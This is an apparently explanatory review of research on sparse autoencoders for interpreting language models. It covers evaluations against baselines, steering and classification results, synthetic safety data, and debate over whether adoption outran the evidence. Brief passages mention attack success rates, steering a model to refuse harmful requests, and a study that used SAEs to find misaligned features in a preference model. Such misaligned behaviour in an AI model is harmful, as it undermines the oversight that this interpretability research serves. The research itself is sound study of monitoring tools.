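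The toxicity classifier labels a text as toxic if any of a chosen set of latents fires on it. The team chose latents that fired more often on toxic text than on clean text. With a tenth of the labelled examples, the classifier performed about 99% as well as with all of them. Latents chosen in English also worked in several European languages, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Choosing the latents still requires labels, so the obvious comparison is with an ordinary probe trained on the same labels, and probes had usually performed better in earlier tests.

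#### Safety data for missing concepts

The synthetic data project is closer to discovery. The Qwen team looked for latents with safety-related descriptions that its existing training examples never activated, and a language model wrote new examples for each one. The team kept only the examples that activated the intended latent, so it is unsurprising that they covered 99.74% of the target latents.

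The effect on the trained model is more informative. Fine-tuning on 4,000 real safety examples and 4,000 targeted ones gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 real examples. It almost matched the 78.75% from 120,000 real examples. But the accuracy figure combines two kinds of error:

Safety accuracy = 100% − (successful attacks + refusals of harmless requests) ÷ 2

Using targeted instead of untargeted synthetic data reduced refusals of harmless requests from 36% to 20.5%, but raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 20% to 24%. That may be a good trade for a chat product, though it doesn't show that the targeted examples made the model harder to misuse.

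#### Training against unwanted behaviour

Qwen models occasionally switch into the wrong language in the middle of an answer. Deng and colleagues found that latents for the new language became more active shortly before the switch. They added a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalises a language's latents for rising above their usual level in text written in other languages:

Total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of ReLU(z − α)

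Here z is the latent's value before the SAE decides which latents are active, and α is its usual average. The SAE is needed only during training, so the finished model runs without it. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning and both alternatives in the experiments the table draws on, but its advantage depended on the model. In Qwen3-8B, it cut switches into Chinese from 0.96% to 0.66%, compared with 0.70% for the best alternative. It cut switches into Korean from 0.43% to 0.07%, compared with 0.22% for the best alternative.

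Endless repetition required a different approach, because the latents involved were also active when a model had good reason to repeat something, such as a question the user had asked it to copy. During reinforcement learning, the team used these latents to make the model repeat itself in one answer from each group it produced, so that training regularly had bad examples to discourage. Repetition fell much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning, although results on general benchmarks were mixed. The team had first tried steering the model towards better answers, but steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning. They did not test whether repetitive examples made in a simpler way, such as by copying a passage in a loop, would work as well.

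These two results are somewhat at odds with the claim that SAEs are best for unknown concepts, because the team knew exactly which behaviours it wanted to remove. Both involve concrete concepts that are easy to recognise in text, as in the regex case.

### How much work continues?

The 2025 *Shallow Review*, a survey of technical AI safety research, estimated that 50 to 100 full-time researchers were working in this area. This rough figure suggests that SAE research continued elsewhere after Google DeepMind's decision. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues also lists more studies for 2026 than for 2025, though its dates are only a rough guide to growth.

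New SAE suites also continue to appear. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3, since Qwen-Scope mostly covers base models. The new SAEs cover attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream, and their training text is public, which makes the work easier to reproduce.

Researchers are using the new suites to study SAEs as well as language models. In November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reported tests of 44 released SAEs from four collections, including both Gemma Scope suites, and six more from Qwen-Scope. Some of the continuing SAE research is therefore about the flaws of SAEs, and a count of papers can't separate it from research that uses SAEs to study other things.

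## Did adoption run ahead of the evidence?

Adoption did run ahead of the evidence that SAEs were useful in practice. AI labs and academic groups spent most of 2024 making SAEs larger, more accurate and easier to use, but the first broad comparisons with strong baselines appeared only in early 2025. Some smaller comparisons came earlier, and several favoured SAEs, so adopters weren't ignoring a record of failure.

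### What people knew at each step

SHIFT was the best-known early success, and two smaller results also encouraged adopters. In April 2024, Nanda (2024) reported an experiment with Arthur Conmy on GPT-2 XL in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. A single SAE latent for anger was a "Pareto-improvement" over an existing steering vector, meaning it was better in at least one respect and no worse in the others. That summer, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) found that TopK SAEs could almost match features learned with labels for editing how a model works out which of two named people receives something.

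| Date | Step in adoption | Best evidence of practical usefulness so far |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first SAE paper, and Nanda posts an open replication 19 days later | None on a practical task, though latents were easier to interpret than neurons |
| February 2024 | Bloom releases SAEs for GPT-2 small | No change |
| March and April 2024 | Neuronpedia launches its SAE tools, and Google DeepMind's team concentrates on SAEs | SHIFT removes a gender cue from a classifier, and one anger latent beats a steering vector |
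| May 2024 | Anthropic reports on Claude 3 Sonnet and opens Golden Gate Claude to the public | Latents beat directions computed from a handful of examples |
| June and July 2024 | OpenAI reports on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope | TopK SAEs almost match supervised features on one editing task |
| Later in 2024 | Llama Scope and Goodfire's service for Llama 3.3 70B appear | SAEs beat supervised directions at keeping regexes out of code |
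| January to March 2025 | Anthropic publishes attribution graphs, and Google DeepMind cuts back | SAEs help with auditing and with finding hypotheses in text, but lose broad tests of classification and steering |

Each favourable result from 2024 concerned a single task, and a stronger baseline could have changed some of them, as happened when SHIFT was later compared with word deletion. Kantamneni and Engels describe how easily such results can change in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about their study of 113 datasets. SAE probes at first seemed to outperform the baselines on some very noisy datasets, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped choosing methods by their test scores. They say this happened repeatedly, although they "really wanted SAEs to win".

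### The case that investment outran validation

The criticism can be set out as an argument:

1. Researchers invested heavily in SAEs.
2. Until late 2024, they seldom compared SAEs with strong baselines on practical tasks.
3. They could have made such comparisons earlier.
4. Investment therefore ran ahead of validation.

There is good evidence of heavy investment in SAEs. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. Researchers published six new or revised designs between 26 April and 31 July that year, according to the dates in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Shallow Review's later estimate of 50 to 100 full-time researchers is small in absolute terms, so the investment was heavy only relative to the rest of interpretability. Smith and colleagues thought much of the interpretability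 community had put a lot of energy into SAEs.

Comparisons on practical tasks were also scarce. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of three positive results and only two negative ones. The positive results were SHIFT, the regex work, and a study in which Smith and Brinkmann used SAEs to find misaligned features in a preference model, which scores a chat model's answers. Each examined one example in detail, and the baselines varied in rigour. Karvonen and colleagues similarly found that most earlier work had measured progress with proxies of unclear practical relevance. They first released SAEBench on 11 December 2024 to address this. Nanda reviewed the evidence that year in an invited NeurIPS workshop talk, *Sparse Autoencoders - Assessing the evidence*.

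It is harder to tell whether anyone could have run the comparisons earlier. The baselines were not new. A commenter in the discussion that Marks joined under Google DeepMind's post recalled a 2023 project from the MATS mentoring programme that had compared linear probes, principal components and differences between averages. The project left out SAEs because researchers were only just discovering them. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposed testing SAEs on specific tasks against dictionaries built with knowledge of the relevant concepts, and other researchers were already citing that proposal in September 2024. Small SAEs were also cheap, at a dollar or two each for Bloom's GPT-2 suite. A modest test was therefore possible by spring 2024, although a test on a model the size of Gemma 2 9B would have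 cost far more.

### Early warnings

Some doubts about sparse autoencoders date from when the method first became popular. When results on random models drew attention in 2025, a commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that Anthropic's first paper had included the same kind of control. Three later warnings were more directly about usefulness.

#### Casper's ten predictions

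On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. The paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out on 21 May, and Casper scored his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024).

Casper gave three of his ten predictions a probability of 80% or more, and all three came true. In those three, he predicted that people would judge latents by looking at the text that activated them, that Anthropic would steer the model with hand-picked latents, and that it would show a hand-picked example of some useful type of task. He gave the other seven probabilities between 5% and 25%, and none came true. Most of these required SAEs to compete with an existing method. One was that Anthropic would use SAEs to find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as someone could by screening the training data.

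The predictions implied an average of 3.74 successes, so three successes gave a score of 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of expectations. The score is weak evidence for that, because Casper's own probabilities made such a result fairly likely. If the seven were independent, the chance that none would happen was

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33

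Casper's main criticism, which doesn't depend on the score, was that Anthropic had presented its interpretability work as safety research without showing that SAEs beat other methods on a practical task. Casper was starting to suspect "safety washing", meaning that the work served Anthropic's reputation more than practical safety. However, Casper did not consider SAE research misguided, and praised SHIFT as a useful proof of concept.

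The post was well received on LessWrong, which curated it, and several readers agreed that Anthropic should have included more comparisons. Some defended Anthropic against the charge of overselling. They noted that its researchers had been open about how much remained unsolved, and that the false claim that the problem was solved came from the investment firm a16z. Casper called these points "basically fair". Another reader argued that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments, whereas only a lab could test whether SAEs scaled to a model like Claude. That is a reasonable division of labour, provided somebody runs the missing experiments.

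A Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, tested whether the gap had closed a year later. It would resolve to "yes" if researchers publicly achieved at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no". Three had already happened, so "yes" required five of the remaining seven, and the result shows only that SAEs had not become useful across most of Casper's list.

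#### Chaudhary and Geiger's test of four public SAEs

In September 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether SAEs separate knowledge of a city's country from knowledge of its continent (*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*). They used RAVEL, the editing test that SAEBench also includes, with 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small gave correctly.

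Suppose the model is reading about Paris. From a run on Tokyo, the researchers copy the values of the latents that seem to encode the country. If those latents encode only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The researchers trained a mask to select which latents to copy. Their score averaged how often the model gave the intended country and how often it gave the intended continent. An unmodified model would score roughly 50 out of 100, because it would get the continents right but almost none of the new countries.

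The table shows scores for changing the country while keeping the continent.

| What the researchers edited | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with supervision | 94 | 94 |
| Coordinates of the residual stream | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom's SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo Research's two SAEs | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

The coordinates that Chaudhary and Geiger call neurons are not MLP neurons, which makes them a weak baseline. At layer 1, editing them produced the right country 96% of the time but kept the right continent only 46% of the time. Only OpenAI's SAE did about as well. The supervised directions show that the two facts can be separated, so the SAEs' poor scores don't just reflect how the model stores those facts. Reconstruction error was part of the problem. At layer 1, inserting Bloom's reconstructions without any edit reduced the model's accuracy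 about the cities to 56%.

The study covered one old model and one pair of facts, so it is limited evidence about SAEs in general. It had little visible influence on investment in SAEs in 2024, but it was one of the two negative results that Kantamneni and colleagues knew of, along with the unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues.

#### Anthropic tests its own steering

On 25 October 2024, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, a quantitative follow-up to the Golden Gate demonstration. Its researchers chose 29 latents related to social bias and political views from the SAE with 34 million latents. They steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each one and measured bias, political answers and general knowledge.

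The same range of steering strengths left general knowledge largely intact for all 29 latents. Performance fell sharply beyond that range, but within it steering often worked as intended. Strengthening a latent for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and strengthening a latent for considering multiple perspectives reduced several kinds of bias.

The side effects were hard to predict. A latent for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion latent also changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a latent specifically about immigration. Anthropic concluded that the text that activates a latent is not a reliable guide to its effect on the output, and that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

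This was a useful test by the lab with the most invested in the method, and it came five months after Casper's criticism. But it did not fully answer that criticism, because the researchers did not compare SAE steering with ordinary steering vectors. In a preliminary comparison, prompting had about as much effect on the intended topic as SAE steering and caused similar side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024), which appeared the following month, used an SAE to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests. It found that steering damaged the model's overall performance, and treated Anthropic's result as similar. Kantamneni and colleagues did not count Anthropic's evaluation among the negative results they knew of, perhaps because its results were mixed and it had no strong baseline.

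### Was it reasonable to adopt first and test later?

One reply to the criticism is that exploratory research has to start before anyone can validate it. Kantamneni and Engels make a similar point in their post, noting that many great scientific advances took years to produce results. They think it reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious form of SAE, but they distinguish this from believing that current SAEs are already good.

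Researchers didn't need to beat other methods on a benchmark to justify training the first SAEs on a language model or finding out whether the method worked on Claude. The six designs that appeared within about three months in 2024 are harder to justify as exploration. By then researchers were refining the method, and they mostly measured the refinements by reconstruction and sparsity. Tests on small models would have needed little compute and would not have stopped anyone from exploring.

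How far adoption ran ahead of the evidence also depends on what people wanted SAEs for. Marks had treated them as a form of clustering with some connection to a model's internal mechanisms, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. Many others had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features, and Marks came to accept that they needed to revise their views substantially. The evidence available in 2024 reasonably supported using SAEs to explore a model, but gave very little support for relying on such a list to certify that a model was safe.

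Defenders can also say that a fair test needed good SAEs trained on capable models, which outsiders did not have before Gemma Scope. Chaudhary and Geiger's results give this some support. Bloom's SAEs had been public since February 2024, so somebody could have run part of the test that spring, but the verdict would have been too harsh. OpenAI's SAE, the best of the four they tested, came out only in June. Makelov also found that TopK and Gated SAEs generally beat other designs.

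Waiting for better SAEs before testing them made more sense for editing and steering than for classification. On classification, newer designs did not clearly beat the one from October 2023. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that the number of latents made relatively little difference to their probes. If the quality of the SAEs had been the main problem, both should have mattered more. An early test of classification would therefore probably have reached much the same conclusion as the later ones, at least on a smaller model.

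The remaining defence is that the field corrected itself quickly. Google DeepMind's announcement came less than 18 months after Anthropic's first paper. It is hard to say what speed would be normal, but if artificial general intelligence could arrive within two to five years, as Google DeepMind's team later thought, 18 months is 30% to 75% of the available time.

These replies justify the early exploration and some of the delay in testing, but not spending so much of 2024 on improving reconstruction and sparsity. The critics are therefore right about priorities, though researchers could not have had the results of 2025 in 2023.

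### Released weights spread the method and then tested it

Public SAEs helped people adopt the method before anyone had validated it. They also supplied most of the material for the negative studies.

| Study | Date | SAEs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and Geiger | September 2024 | Public SAEs for GPT-2 small from OpenAI, Apollo Research and Bloom |
| Farrell and colleagues | October 2024 | Gemma Scope, in the comparison with an existing unlearning method |
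| Anthropic | October 2024 | Its own private SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | January 2025 | Gemma Scope, with descriptions from Neuronpedia |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and the SAEs trained for SAEBench |
| Smith and colleagues | March 2025 | Gemma Scope, then versions retrained or fine-tuned on chat data |

Some of these researchers could have done their work without public weights. The test on GPT-2 and the main unlearning comparison needed only fairly small SAEs. AxBench needed SAEs at four positions across two models. A well-funded academic group could probably have trained those, but AxBench also relied on existing descriptions for its 2,000 concepts. Google DeepMind could train any SAEs it needed.

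The study of 113 datasets would have been much harder without Gemma Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the range of available Gemma Scope SAEs before their main experiments, then used dictionaries of up to a million latents. Without that search, a defender of SAEs could have said the researchers had picked the wrong size or sparsity.

Public weights also made the negative results more convincing. When an outside group trains its own SAE and it fails, the group may simply have trained it badly. Bad training is a much less plausible explanation when a leading lab trained the SAE at great expense and recommended it to other researchers. Farrell and colleagues published negative results within three months of Gemma Scope's release, AxBench followed within six months, and Google DeepMind's own test within eight. Public weights encouraged premature adoption, but they probably also helped end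 it sooner.

#### Did one suite's defects look general?

Peng and colleagues trace the pessimism about SAEs to two papers, AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Both relied mainly on Gemma Scope, so a large change of opinion depended considerably on one lab's SAEs.

Some of the failures came from how Google DeepMind trained that suite. In the harmful-request test, Smith and colleagues closed about half the gap between the SAEs and ordinary probes by fine-tuning the SAEs on real chat data. Anyone who tested only the released SAEs would have overestimated how badly SAEs do on this task.

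Another likely cause is that Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope mostly on English. Three of the eight datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used to test shifted data involved a change of language. They also used a single SAE for all eight, because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents. The latent that recognised "living room" but not its French translation may therefore reflect Gemma Scope's training text more than a weakness of SAEs in general. But the training text can't explain all the poor results on shifted data, because SAE probes also did badly at identifying politicians after changes to the names, and at judging whether one piece of text follows from another.

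The broader finding, that SAEs rarely beat good baselines, does not depend on Gemma Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with Llama Scope, which a different team trained with a different design. Chaudhary and Geiger used SAEs from three other sources, and Anthropic used its own. All these SAEs use the same basic method, so they could share a flaw that some future design will fix, but that flaw would apply to SAEs of this period generally rather than to one release.

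AxBench's steering result is the most exposed to this problem because it relied on a single suite and on published descriptions that Jørgensen and Hansen later improved on. The low average score fairly measures what someone would have got in early 2025 by looking up a concept on Neuronpedia and steering with the matching latent. It is a less reliable measure of how well SAE latents can steer when people choose them carefully.
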